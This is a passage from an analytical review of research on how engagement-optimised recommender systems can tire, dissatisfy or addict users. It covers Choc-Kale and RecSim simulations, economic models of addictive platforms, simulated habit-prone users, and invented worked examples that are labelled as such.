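or zero if that is negative. Only users with β more than twice α benefit from breaks in this sense, and they are the ones who respond most strongly to recommendations. Suppose β is four times α. Without breaks, interest settles at 0.25 and visits at 0.75 r/c. With breaks at half of all visits, interest settles at 0.5 and visits at r/c, a third higher.

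The objective counts visits, though, and half of these now end in a break prompt. The number of items shown falls from 0.75 r/c to 0.5 r/c. In general, E(1 − b) equals (r/c)(1 − z) at the steady state, so a more rested user always sees fewer items. A platform paid for every item shown would have no reason to suggest breaks to this user.

Saig and Rosenfeld also trained a policy against simulated users. The policy decides only how often each user gets a break, while an existing system makes the recommendations. It tries a few break rates on some users, learns to predict how each user would respond, fits the equations to those predictions and calculates the best rate. The researchers built the simulated users from a million MovieLens ratings. These users follow a step-by-step version of the same equations, in which the effect of each item depends on its rating. The learned policy raised engagement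 by 5.98 per cent over a myopic recommender that never suggests breaks. A simple rule that called a break whenever consumption passed a threshold raised it by 5.74 per cent, but the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight, and breaks were harmful when the threshold was slightly lower.

The gain is modest, and it comes from simulated users whose interest the researchers had assumed would recover with rest. They argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected, but the simulation doesn't measure well-being, so it can't test this. They also say further work must establish how well the model fits real behaviour.

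### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2022) presents an economic model in which platforms earn money from users' attention. Each platform first chooses its addictiveness, d. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join and then divides a limited amount of attention among them. A more addictive platform gives the user less utility overall but more from each extra unit of attention. Users therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms, but once they have joined, they give more attention to the more addictive ones.

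One utility function that fits these assumptions is 1 − e^(−(a − d)), where a is the attention the user gives a platform. The first d units of attention only bring the user's utility up to zero. Ichihashi and Kim suggest, as one interpretation, that early use has built up a tolerance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user has 2 units of attention to spend and gives up 0.1 in utility from other activities for each unit spent. A single platform gets both units even at d = 0, so it gains nothing from being addictive, and the user's net utility is 0.66. If there are two platforms, one that raises its d by 0.2 takes 0.1 units of attention from the other. Both keep raising d until the user is about to drop one of them, which happens at d = 0.51. Each platform still gets one unit, but the user's net utility has fallen to 0.57, below the 0.66 with a single platform.

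Ichihashi and Kim's main result is that when attention is scarce, more competition can make platforms more addictive and users worse off. Competition helps when attention is plentiful, because users who can go elsewhere are harder to keep on a bad service. In the example, a single platform with no limit on attention would raise d to 6.7, and the user would watch 9 units and gain nothing. A curfew limiting use to 2 units would bring d back to 0 and raise the user's utility to 0.66.

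The main result still holds when addictiveness costs money to build. Platforms may then invest so much in it that they could all earn more by agreeing to cut back. Platforms that earn money only from a fixed price set addictiveness to zero, but under some conditions users are still better off with free, addictive services.

The user in this model knows how addictive each platform is and can refuse to join. Ichihashi and Kim say that the model suits people who recognise their weakness and stay away as a precaution, but not those who join and then use the service carefully. The platform doesn't adjust to anything it later observes about the user, so the model represents a design decision, such as infinite scrolling, more than a recommender that learns from each response.

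### When a long horizon protects the user

A far-sighted platform has a reason to keep its users happy if unhappy ones leave. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, work out how strong that reason is. In their model, each item brings the platform revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience, and the two can conflict. The user's state is the sum of past experiences. A user who is on the platform stays for the next step with probability F, which never falls as this sum rises. A user who has left comes back with probability R = (1 − friction) × F, where friction, between 0 and 1, measures how hard it is to win the user back.

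While the user is away, the platform earns nothing and its later revenue loses value. Calvano and colleagues show that this is equivalent to having a user who never leaves but a discount factor that depends on the user's satisfaction. Between one visit and the next, the discount factor is

γF + γ(1 − F) · γR / (1 − γ(1 − R))

The first term covers users who stay, and the second covers those who leave and return. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each user's satisfaction stays constant, for simplicity. With no friction, the platform can expect the equivalent of 5.5 items' revenue from a dissatisfied user (F = 0.5) and 9.1 from a satisfied one (F = 0.9). If users who leave never return, the figures are 1.8 and 5.3.

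One of Calvano and colleagues' more surprising results is that making it harder to win users back can lower a platform's revenue and raise engagement. They explain that this friction can make it worthwhile to offer satisfying content, even when that content earns less per item. If it earns half as much per item, it brings in less overall than the alternative when there is no friction (4.6 against 5.5), but more when users who leave never return (2.6 against 1.8). A more addictive rival is one possible source of friction, so it could push a platform towards treating its users better. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, rivalry over scarce attention makes platforms worse for users. The models differ because Calvano and colleagues' platform can keep people only by satisfying them.

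If the chance of staying depended on accumulated craving instead of satisfaction, the platform would gain under the same formula by increasing that craving. Whether a long horizon protects or harms the user therefore depends mainly on whether the harmful state lowers later engagement, as fatigue does in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, or raises it.

An item can both tire a user and increase craving. Suppose that a recommender can show an item that is bad for the user and earns 0.1 more now than a harmless one. The item tires the user, which lowers engagement by 0.5 at the next step, and this loss halves at each step after that. It also adds craving, which raises engagement by 0.1 at the next step, and this gain fades by 5 per cent per step.

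| Discount factor | Immediate gain | Effect of fatigue | Effect of craving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.43 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.82 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.98 | 1.66 | +0.78 |

A myopic recommender shows the item, one that looks a few steps ahead avoids it, and one that looks much further ahead shows it again, because the craving is weaker than the fatigue at first but lasts longer. An experimenter who trained recommenders only with discount factors of 0 and 0.9 would conclude that looking ahead protects this user, but with only 0.9 and 0.99 they would conclude that it harms the user.

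Even where tired or dissatisfied users do leave, this gives them only limited protection. A platform only has to keep them just willing to stay, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, users at that point gained nothing. Xu and colleagues note that a platform could use their craving model to retain users without burning them out.

A short horizon offers no guarantee either, as Krueger and colleagues showed with myopic learners. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats each user's preferences as fixed, even though they drift towards whatever it shows. The less it experiments with other items, the more it can polarise users. A myopic policy could likewise produce a craving without any planning, by showing whatever gets the most clicks today.

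## RecSim-style environments with a hidden satisfaction state

Calvano and colleagues showed that a far-sighted platform can have good reason to keep its users satisfied. They worked from known equations, but a recommender in training has to learn the value of satisfaction from clicks and watch times. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) trained recommenders on a simulated user with one latent state and two kinds of item. Even in this simple setting, ordinary Q-learning produced very poor policies when the recommender could only estimate the user's satisfaction. Ie and colleagues describe RecSim, a Google platform that includes the same simulated user among its example environments.

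### The parts of RecSim

A researcher builds a RecSim environment by specifying four models. The user model creates simulated users and stores their features, which can be latent (personality, satisfaction, interests) or visible to the recommender (such as demographics). The document model creates the items, each with a topic, a length and a quality. The choice model determines which item a user picks from the recommended list (the slate) and how the user responds to it. The transition model then updates the user's state.

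A researcher can change any of these without changing the others, for example to train a recommender on users with one choice model and test it on users with another.

Because choice and transition are separate, an item can attract a user and disappoint them later. In the environment that Ie and colleagues describe most fully, users see an item's topic before choosing but find out its quality only afterwards, and that quality affects their state. Users also have limited time. Each item uses up its length minus a bonus, and the bonus is larger for items the user likes, so those items make a session longer.

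Researchers trained recommenders in a version of this environment where users' interests shift with exposure and are visible to the recommender. Some users start out interested in low-quality topics. A recommender that learns which topics increase engagement in the long run moves these users towards higher-quality ones, and planning ahead like this raised overall engagement. Like a recommender that induces a craving, it changes what people want in order to get more engagement from them. This does users no harm here because the modeller made high-quality topics more engaging in the long run.

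Martin Mladenov and Chih-wei Hsu (2019), announcing RecSim on Google's research blog, say that faithfully reproducing every aspect of user behaviour is not an explicit goal of the platform. Ie and colleagues don't expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it, and they advise against treating the bundled environments as general benchmarks. They list mood among the things a recommender may have to infer about a user, but none of the three case studies they describe simulates it. *RecSim NG* (2021), a later version of the platform, is meant to support states such as satisfaction and frustration.

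### The Choc-Kale model

Mladenov and colleagues sort content into two kinds. Choc, short for chocolate, is immediately appealing but lowers engagement in the long run. Kale is less attractive now and raises engagement later. The user keeps a running total p, called net positive exposure, which goes up with each Kale, goes down with each Choc, and fades:

p(t+1) = βp(t) + 1 after Kale
p(t+1) = βp(t) − 1 after Choc

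This is the craving-stock equation with β in place of 1 − δ, except that the additions can be negative. An S-shaped curve turns exposure into satisfaction s, which lies between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

The constant τ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to exposure. Engagement with an item varies randomly around s × μ, where μ is higher for Choc than for Kale. The state is p, or equivalently s, which affects behaviour by scaling mean engagement. The recommender's reward is engagement, and the model has no separate measure of welfare, although the item labels suggest one. A copy of the RecSim tutorial, notebook.community's *RecSim Developing an Environment*, calls Kale items nutritious and Choc items regretful.

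An invented example takes β = 0.9, τ = 0.25 and μ = 8 for Choc from the paper by Mladenov and colleagues, but sets μ for Kale to 4 instead of 2. The long-run results below assume that the recommender shows Choc a fixed share of the time and that exposure stays at its average.

| Share of Choc | Exposure | Satisfaction | Engagement per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.92 | 3.70 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.82 | 3.92 |
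| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 100% | −10 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The best fixed mix has slightly less than 20 per cent Choc and earns about 3.9.

A recommender that can observe the user's satisfaction does a little better by choosing when to show Choc. Mladenov and colleagues computed the long-run value of showing each item at each level of satisfaction, and found that Kale was better below a certain level and Choc was better above it. The recommender therefore uses Kale to raise satisfaction before showing Choc.

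A rough calculation with the example's numbers gives the satisfaction level s above which the policy should show Choc. Choc produces 4s more engagement than Kale now, but it leaves exposure 2 lower at the next step, 1.8 lower at the one after, and so on, for a total of 20. Each unit of exposure adds about 0.25s(1 − s) to satisfaction, and each unit of satisfaction adds 4.8 to engagement when a fifth of the items are Choc. The later loss is therefore about 24s(1 − s), which is smaller than the immediate gain of 4s when s is above 0.83. Near the top of the S-curve, satisfaction hardly responds to exposure, so showing Choc to a very satisfied user reduces later engagement only slightly.

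This means repeating a cycle of four Kales and then one Choc. Satisfaction drops to 0.78 after the Choc and climbs back to 0.85 before the next one, and engagement averages 3.94.

This policy exploits satisfaction by giving satisfied users worse items, which they will tolerate. Users end up moderately less satisfied, at around 0.8 instead of the 0.92 they could have reached. Pushing satisfaction much lower would not benefit the recommender, because the modeller made engagement proportional to satisfaction.

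A myopic recommender always shows Choc, which earns more engagement than Kale at any given level of satisfaction. If a platform switches a fully satisfied user from all Kale to all Choc, engagement doubles from 3.70 to 7.39 on the first item, drops below 3.70 at the ninth, and eventually sinks to 0.61. Total engagement stays above the all-Kale total for 17 items, so a trial of that length would favour Choc.

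### Why trial and error misses the best policy

A single recommendation makes very little difference to a user like this. Suppose a recommender following the four-Kale cycle once shows a Choc in place of the first Kale. It gains 3.1 in engagement immediately but loses about 3.7 later, a net loss of 0.6, with roughly nine tenths of the later loss spread over the next 20 items. Mladenov and colleagues added random noise to engagement with a standard deviation of 0.5 per item, which gives the total over 20 items a standard deviation of about 2.2. The recommender would have to average over many similar cases to detect the mistake.

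A recommender also has to recognise which cases are similar, and this is harder when it can't see satisfaction. Mladenov and colleagues ran Q-learning ten times with random noise added to the satisfaction level the recommender received. The values of Choc and Kale were close at every level of satisfaction even without noise, and the noise made them almost indistinguishable at all but the highest levels. A recommender that picks the item with the higher estimated value is then close to guessing for most users.

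If a recommender's summary of the user's history leaves out something that affects the user's next state, its value estimates will be biased however many users it observes. Mladenov and colleagues cite an upper bound on the resulting error that grows quickly with the horizon, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ) by 5 and the bound by 125. This is a worst case, but it means that far-sighted recommenders, which most need to know the user's state, can also make the largest errors when they misjudge it.

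Real users may change much more slowly than the simulated one. Mladenov and colleagues cite experiments in which the quality and number of ads changed people's tendency to click over months, and more varied recommendations on YouTube had similarly slow effects. They estimate that a recommender's influence on a user's state can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. In their own model, with β = 0.9, exposure loses half its value in about seven steps.

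These difficulties also apply to harmful strategies. A recommender that could gain by slowly making its users dissatisfied or dependent would face the same small differences and the same noise. If a policy trained in such an environment doesn't harm users in this way, it may simply have failed to learn how, and the incentive may still exist.

### Making the differences larger

Mladenov and colleagues propose a remedy called action aggregation, in which the recommender chooses Choc or Kale once and then repeats that choice for k steps. If Kale is the right choice throughout those steps, repeating it loses no value, while repeating Choc makes the same mistake k times. The gap between the two values therefore grows, and noise is less likely to hide it. They call this advantage amplification, because "advantage" is the technical name for such a gap.

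Committing to an action for several steps makes the recommender react late when the best choice changes mid-run. Let L be the most that the long-run value of an action can change from one step to the next. Mladenov and colleagues prove that committing for k steps loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ) in total value, which is small if the user changes slowly. They also prove a lower bound on the new gap. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, an original gap of A becomes at least about 4.9A − 1,030L, provided A is at least 10L. The theorem therefore guarantees a wider gap only where A is more than about 260 times L. It gives no such guarantee for most users, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

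In the main experiment, the researchers trained ten recommenders at each setting. Each learned from 30,000 steps of randomly chosen items, with satisfaction divided into 50 levels. The researchers then measured each recommender's discounted engagement over 100 test runs of 1,000 steps. When γ was 0.99, action aggregation with runs of three or five increased engagement up to almost twofold. Ie and colleagues report that it also made the learned policies almost as good as policies for a recommender with perfect information about satisfaction.

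A second method applies an artificial penalty whenever the recommender switches between Choc and Kale. The recommender can still react to a sudden change if the change is important enough to outweigh the penalty. The gains were smaller, and recommenders with too high a penalty did worse than those with none.

Mladenov and colleagues suspect that aggregation did better because it also improved the training data. A calculation with their settings supports this. If a recommender picks Choc or Kale at random at every step, exposure varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so satisfaction is mostly between 0.36 and 0.64. If it picks at random but repeats each choice five times, the standard deviation is about 5.1 at the end of each run, so satisfaction is mostly between 0.22 and 0.78. Repeating choices therefore produces data on many more of the very satisfied and very dissatisfied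 users for whom the choice matters. Part of the measured gain may come from this better exploration and the rest from amplification.

In a second experiment, items could fall anywhere between Choc and Kale, and the recommender could only nudge users by setting a target. The user then picked from seven items, usually one close to the target. All seven were similar to the user's last choice, so the recommender had to move users gradually. The improvement was comparable to that in the main experiment.

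These studies train policies against a user with a changing latent state, which makes them some of the more direct evidence available. But the researchers were studying how to learn a good long-term policy, and they scored the results by engagement alone. They don't report how satisfied the simulated users were under each trained policy.

### A larger environment of the same kind

In *FedSlate*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained recommenders on RecSim's fuller version of the Choc-Kale user. Each item has a kaleness k between 0 and 1, and exposure changes by 2(k − ½) plus noise, so an item halfway between Choc and Kale leaves it unchanged on average. The user chooses an item from a slate with probability proportional to e^(1−k). The user takes the Choc 73 per cent of the time when offered one pure Choc and one pure Kale. To get this user to choose Kale, a recommender has to leave most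 of the Choc off the slate.

Deng and colleagues print a formula for engagement that depends on kaleness but not on satisfaction. Taken literally, satisfaction would have no effect on behaviour, and a recommender should simply show the more engaging kind of item. But their discussion assumes that too much Choc reduces later engagement, as it does in Mladenov and colleagues' model.

There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order a slate of ten items from a pool of 100, too many to value one by one. Deng and colleagues used SlateQ, which learns a value for each item and weights that value by the chance that the user will pick the item. With slates of ten, SlateQ scored up to 1,115 from a pool of 100 items and 1,118 from a pool of 500, while random recommendations averaged 943 and 939. This comparison somewhat overstates SlateQ's advantage, because it uses SlateQ's best result in training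 but the average result for random recommendations. With slates of three from a pool of ten, SlateQ never converged on a policy and did much worse than random.

In a related test, a recommender that aimed for immediate reward earned 982, only slightly more than a random one. Deng and colleagues explain that such a recommender tends to show Choc, which reduces later engagement. The Choc-Kale equations predict this for a myopic policy, so the result confirms that the environment works as designed. Deng and colleagues also gave their recommender a noisy reading of the user's satisfaction and a record of recent engagement, which made its task easier than that of a recommender that sees only behaviour. As in the earlier study, the scores measure engagement, not how satisfied users were at the end.

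### Near neighbours of a craving or tired user

There appears to be no published extension of RecSim whose users have a mood, a craving or fatigue. Two studies outside RecSim come close.

Kostas, Thomas and Theocharous (2021), in *Edge-Compatible Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations*, trained recommenders on sessions of five recommendations. The user's internal state starts at 0 and rises by 0, 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, whenever the recommender shows a low-relevance item. Once the state reaches 0.8, every reward for the rest of the session is ten times as large. The best item normally earns 4, so a myopic recommender earns at most 20 per session. A recommender that gives up most of its first reward by showing a low-relevance item has a one in three chance of raising the state to 0.8 immediately, and can then earn 160 from the other four recommendations.

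Kostas and colleagues suggest that the state might represent growing interest in better content or trust in the recommender. They report that their algorithm learned effective strategies in this environment. But nothing in the equations makes the state good for the user. The training results would be the same if the state stood for craving, but a policy that accepted lower rewards at first to raise it would then be inducing a compulsive state.

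The other study, *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023), includes a toy user who behaves as if tired. After ten recommendations in a row, this user disengages for 100 steps. Zhu and Van Roy say that the recommender should skip every tenth recommendation. If it never skips, the user is engaged for only 10 of every 110 steps. But as they define the reward, the recommender earns a point whenever the user is engaged, whether or not it recommends anything, so it would do just as well by recommending nothing. A modeller who wants to study fatigue has to specify what the platform gains from each item, because otherwise the best policy may be to recommend nothing.

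Zhu and Van Roy also analyse a user with a hidden satisfaction level who gives no positive feedback until satisfaction reaches a target. In their simplest case, one kind of item raises satisfaction by 1, the other does nothing, and the user leaves after T items. The recommender gets positive feedback only if all T items are the kind that raises satisfaction. If it picks items at random, it needs on the order of 2^T users to find the right sequence, or about a thousand when T is 10. If it guesses which kind is right and recommends only that kind for a whole session, it has an even chance of success with each user. Action aggregation also relies on this kind of persistence.

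### Adding craving to the Choc-Kale user

In the Choc-Kale model, a dissatisfied user engages less with everything. A compulsive user might go on watching Choc while enjoying it less. The following extension is invented, with the same numbers as before. Kale still earns 4s on average, but Choc now earns

8(s + (1 − s)κc)

Here c is the recent share of Choc, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of craving. A fully satisfied user responds to Choc as before. When satisfaction falls, craving restores part of the lost engagement, and more of it if the user has recently had a lot of Choc. Setting κ = 0 gives the original model.

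If the recent share of Choc, c, fades at the same rate as exposure, p, then c = (10 − p)/20, so the extension doesn't need a new state. Like the craving stock, exposure can represent lost enjoyment or growing desire, and here it represents both.

If the recommender shows Choc a fixed share c of the time, engagement averages

4s(1 − c) + 8c(s + (1 − s)κc)

| Craving strength κ | 20% Choc (satisfaction 0.82) | 70% Choc (satisfaction 0.27) | 100% Choc (satisfaction 0.08) |
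|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 1.83 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 3.94 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| 0.45 | 3.95 | 3.12 | 3.93 |
| 0.46 | 3.95 | 3.15 | 4.01 |
| 0.60 | 3.96 | 3.55 | 5.04 |

Up to κ = 0.45, the best mix stays at about 20 per cent Choc. Just above that, it jumps to 100 per cent, and satisfaction falls from about 0.82 to 0.08. Engagement is almost the same on both sides of the jump, so a platform that measured only engagement would barely notice the harm to its users.

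The κ at which the best mix jumps to all Choc depends on how engaging Kale is. With the paper's μ of 2 for Kale, the best mix without craving is about a third Choc, and the jump comes near κ = 0.31. Making wholesome content less engaging in the model therefore lowers the level of craving at which serving only Choc becomes the best policy.

Data from a platform that recommends little Choc would barely help the modeller estimate κ, the strength of the craving. When 20 per cent of recommendations are Choc, raising κ from 0 to 0.6 increases engagement by only 1 per cent, because users rarely have enough Choc to develop a craving. The same change makes engagement more than eight times as high if every recommendation is Choc. The platform would have to try recommending mostly Choc to measure κ, or the modeller would have to assume a value.

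How a recommender learns also affects whether it finds the craving policy. Just above the jump, mixes with around 70 per cent Choc earn less than either extreme, because they destroy satisfaction without building a full craving. A recommender that starts with half Choc and half Kale and adjusts the mix in small steps would move towards Kale for any κ below about 0.85. It would settle on a policy that keeps users fairly satisfied, even though all Choc would earn more.

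A recommender that tries long runs of Choc doesn't have this problem. At κ = 0.46, switching a user from the 20 per cent mix to all Choc gives engagement of 6.7 on the first item. Engagement then falls to a low of about 3.85 after 16 items and recovers to 4.01. It never falls much below the old mix's 3.95, so continuing carries little penalty. Action aggregation might therefore make the harmful policy easier to learn, as it did for the better policy when there was no craving. No one appears to have tested this.

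Adding satisfaction to the reward would change the best policy, but the weight it needs depends on κ. At κ = 0.46, the 20 per cent mix beats all Choc if a unit of satisfaction counts for more than about 0.08 units of engagement. At κ = 0.6, that threshold is almost 1.5. The platform would also need to measure satisfaction directly, such as with a survey, since it can no longer infer satisfaction from watch time.

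Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a recommender that has no influence on the user would miss this case. Such a recommender would show only Choc, which always earns more immediate engagement. The all-Choc policy therefore passes the test, while the mostly-Kale policy fails because it gives up engagement now to make the user more satisfied later.

A more suitable comparison removes only the craving, by training one recommender on users with κ = 0.46 and another on users with κ = 0. If both learn the best fixed mix for their users, the first shows only Choc and the second shows about 20 per cent Choc. Since the two groups differ only in craving, the first recommender shows more Choc because craving increases the reward for showing it.

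## Experiments with habit-prone simulated users

The Choc-Kale user's satisfaction follows a fixed formula, so only the recommender learns. Researchers based mainly at the University of Milan-Bicocca have built simulated users who learn too. These users find out by trial and error how a platform affects them, form habits, and sometimes settle into heavy use that does them more harm than good. Bolis and colleagues presented one version in 2025, and *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tested recommenders designed to prevent the heavy use. In both studies, the user and the recommender learn at the same time. The work builds on a model of non-drug addictions, such as gambling, that did not include a recommender.

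### How a learning user gets stuck

In that earlier model, Ognibene and colleagues start the user near the middle of a row of eight states, with a healthy reward worth 1 at one end and an addictive reward worth 10 at the other. The user returns to the start after collecting the healthy reward, but after collecting the addictive one must first escape 14 further states that represent damage to health and social life. These states typically give a reward of −1.2 each, and leaving gives −4. If later losses count in full, the total reward becomes negative once the user has passed through more than five of these states. Actions there have unpredictable results, so getting out can take much longer, and the healthy reward is better on average.

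The layout comes from research on drug addiction. *A Multilevel Computational Characterization of Endophenotypes in Addiction* used 20 states, with the same two rewards and a similar series of after-effects following the larger one. Many models of drug addiction also assume that the drug distorts the brain's learning signal. Ognibene and colleagues left that signal intact to test whether complicated after-effects were enough to trap a user.

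The simulated user picks one action in ten at random and chooses the rest by the mixed habit-and-planning value, in which β is the weight of planning. Only the healthy reward is available for the first 50 steps, and both rewards are available for the next 1,000. The experiment included 900 users at each of six values of β. A user counted as addicted if they visited the addictive reward more often than the healthy one.

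Users with identical settings split into two groups, one choosing the healthy reward almost exclusively and the other the addictive one. The addicted users settled into their pattern in under 100 steps, so a few early choices determined the outcome. Giving users more time with only the healthy reward available, up to 1,000 steps, made addiction less common at every value of β.

Early choices matter so much because habit values reflect the addictive reward long before they reflect the losses that follow it. The habit value of an action moves 5 per cent of the way towards each new result. If all values start at zero, one visit raises the value of taking the addictive reward to 0.5, while one visit to the healthy reward raises its value to only 0.05. Q-learning rates a state by the best action available there, and an untried action still counts as zero. An after-effect state therefore looks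 harmless until the user has tried all nine actions in it and each one has led to a loss. There are 14 such states, so the user has 126 combinations to try. Most users who relied on habit alone and became addicted eventually switched to the healthy reward, but only after about 100,000 steps.

Planning doesn't necessarily prevent addiction. Working out the best policy takes about 5,000 planning calculations, and the standard user makes 50 per step. In the populations limited to 50, about half the users were addicted after 1,000 steps and up to 90 per cent after 10,000. With 500 calculations per step, up to 20 per cent were addicted after 1,000 steps and none after 10,000. More of the weaker planners became addicted over time because they kept returning to the addictive reward and learned little about the alternatives. Users who combined planning and habit (intermediate values of β) generally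 resisted addiction better than those who relied on only one.

Healthy users could also become addicted later. In a separate test, the researchers moved the healthy reward to a different place after 2,500 steps, and a significant share of users who had been choosing it switched to the addictive reward. Pure planners switched fastest. No agent in this model chooses to move the reward, but on a platform that can change which content is easy to find, the recommender could make a similar change.

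Ognibene and colleagues explain why they didn't simply make the user short-sighted. A user who gives little weight to the future would be correct to take the addictive reward, as Becker and Murphy's addicts are, and would have no sense of being unable to stop. The simulated users instead make a mistake by their own standards. But not every mistake is a compulsion, and this causes trouble once the model includes a recommender.

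### Adding a recommender

Bolis and colleagues modeled the addictive reward as a social media platform. Their model separates light use from heavy use, and heavy use leads to after-effects. When the user is on the platform, a four-armed bandit, a simple learning rule with four options, chooses what to offer. It keeps a running estimate of how well each option has done with the user and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but tries the others often enough to keep learning.

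The researchers ran 900 simulations per setting. The balance between habit and planning again affected how many users became addicted, but intermediate values of β no longer protected users best. More users became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy state from them.

That last result does not by itself show an effect of the platform. Users can't choose a better option they don't know about, and Bolis and colleagues count anyone who fails to follow the best policy as addicted, so some rise in the number of addicted users is expected whatever the recommender does. The result agrees with Ognibene and colleagues' finding that users who got to know the healthy reward first were safer. A recommender could contribute by keeping users so busy that they never discover the alternative, but testing this would require running the same users with random recommendations to see whether fewer of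 them missed it.

### Three populations and two kinds of recommender module

Livella and colleagues model the user and the recommender as two players with different rewards. The user moves among healthy states, neutral states, brief use, prolonged use, after-effects and "balanced" states, in which the user can spend a short time on social media with little harm. The user has three actions, labelled Goal, Wait and Drug, the last a name kept from older models. Each brief session can turn into a prolonged one. If the probability of this is 50 per cent, for example, only one user in eight gets through three brief sessions without a prolonged one. The model also includes a way out of prolonged use, so entering it doesn't have to lead to harm.

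The experiments used three simulated populations. Most content is highly addictive for users in the ADD population, most is not for those in NOSM, and NTRL users have some of each. The researchers also varied β and the recommender's learning speed, and ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. To see how much the results depended on chance, they drew 50 of the 200 runs at random, 100 times. This measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same user model, but not how much it would change with a different one.

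Each recommender consists of bandit modules. A PutIn module receives a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. A PutOut module receives +1 when the user avoids the content and −1 when use is prolonged. The baseline, which represents a platform interested only in engagement, has two PutIn modules. Livella and colleagues compared this baseline with a PutIn-PutOut recommender, which has one module of each kind, and with a paired recommender, in which feedback to one module can also update the other.

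The researchers divided each run into 200-step segments and sorted the user's behaviour in each segment into one of four classes. Healthy users follow the policy that is best in the long run. Addicted users choose short-term rewards too often. Balanced users alternate between social media and healthy actions, and Uncertain users show no dominant pattern.

With the baseline recommender, most ADD users became addicted and NOSM users gradually left the platform. Balanced use was rare. The PutIn-PutOut recommender reduced addiction and produced more balanced use at first, but many users eventually left. It did better when the PutIn module learned slowly, which gave the PutOut module time to discourage long sessions. The paired recommender made balanced use more stable and substantially reduced addiction in all populations. Its advantage also held when the number of options rose from 4 to 16.

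Livella and colleagues say that their approach achieves this without sacrificing engagement, though they acknowledge that addiction persists under difficult conditions. They report the direction of these effects but no percentages, so a platform couldn't tell from their results how much engagement it would keep or how many users would still be addicted.

### How much the set-up decides

The rewards of the two modules explain much of the shift to balanced use. A brief session is neither avoidance nor prolonged use, so we can assume it gives the PutOut module no reward.

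| What the user does | PutIn reward | PutOut reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the content | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepts it and leaves soon | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Accepts it and stays a long time | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Together, the two rewards favour brief sessions. The paired recommender doesn't add them up, but sharing feedback brings both modules closer to this combined aim. On its own, the PutOut module does best when the user rejects everything, which fits the finding that many users left when the modules learned separately. The simulations therefore show that two simple bandits can learn to keep sessions short when the researchers reward them for it, even while the user's habits are changing. They also show that the speed of learning matters. A bandit that moves its estimate 10 per cent of the way to each new result halves the weight of past results in about 7 updates, while one that moves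 it 1 per cent of the way takes about 69.

To reward short sessions, a real platform would need to know when use has become prolonged. It can easily log prolonged use, but not the point at which that use starts to harm the user. In the simulation, the researchers set that point.

The baseline recommender's results depend heavily on the populations. In an invented example, three of the four kinds of content are addictive for an ADD user, two for an NTRL user and one for a NOSM user. A recommender choosing at random would show them addictive content 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, respectively. An engagement-only recommender that had learned perfectly which content keeps people coming back would show all three populations only addictive content.

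Users who had mostly addictive content available became addicted, and those who had little of it quit, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the recommender. Perhaps the NOSM users had no content that was addictive enough, or they quit before the bandit found it. Either way, the ADD users might have become addicted with random recommendations too. A random baseline would settle this, and it would be most informative on the NTRL population, where the recommender has a real choice between addictive and non-addictive content.

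The test with 16 options has a similar limitation. A larger catalogue makes the bandit's search harder, since each option gets fewer trials. But if the mix of addictive and other content stays the same, the user faces the same temptations as before. The test therefore shows that the method can search a bigger catalogue, but not whether it would work on a user with different weaknesses.

Simulated users in this model also plan less than those in its predecessor, by Ognibene and colleagues. Livella and colleagues fixed the number of planning calculations at two per step because higher numbers made almost no difference in their simpler environment. In the earlier model, going from 50 to 500 could make the difference between a mostly addicted population and one with no addiction. Livella and colleagues attribute their users' addiction to the dominance of habit and the difficulty of exploring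 the environment. It doesn't result from an aftermath too complicated for the users to think through.

### Addicted, slow to learn or badly informed

The three studies use the word "addicted" for different groups of simulated users.

| Simulated user | Ognibene and colleagues | Bolis and colleagues | Livella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that heavy use is a mistake but continues out of habit | Addicted | Addicted | Addicted |
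| Uses heavily because the healthy option is still undiscovered | Addicted | Addicted | Addicted |
| Wanders about without a pattern | Depends on which reward gets more visits | Addicted | Uncertain |
| Alternates short sessions with healthy actions | Depends on which reward gets more visits | Addicted, unless this is the best policy | Balanced |

Livella and colleagues' classes are an improvement because they no longer treat every departure from the best policy as addiction. But they still put compulsive users and badly informed users in the same class. They also make it risky to compare the number of addicted users in the 2025 and 2026 studies, because some users would change class without changing their behaviour.

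Slow learning may account for some of the addiction in these runs. Ognibene and colleagues' habit-only users took around 100,000 steps to recover, and Livella and colleagues' runs last 100,000 steps. The newer environment is simpler, so its users may learn faster, but a user still addicted at the end of a run could be recovering.

The researchers can separate these cases because they can read the model's habit value and planning value at every choice. When the planning value favours leaving but the habit value keeps the user on the platform, the user is acting compulsively in the relevant sense. If both values favour staying because neither reflects the after-effects, the user is badly informed. The researchers could also pause the simulation, give the user accurate information about the consequences and enough planning capacity to use it, and continue. A badly informed user who relies mainly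 on planning would leave almost at once, while one with a strong habit would take longer.

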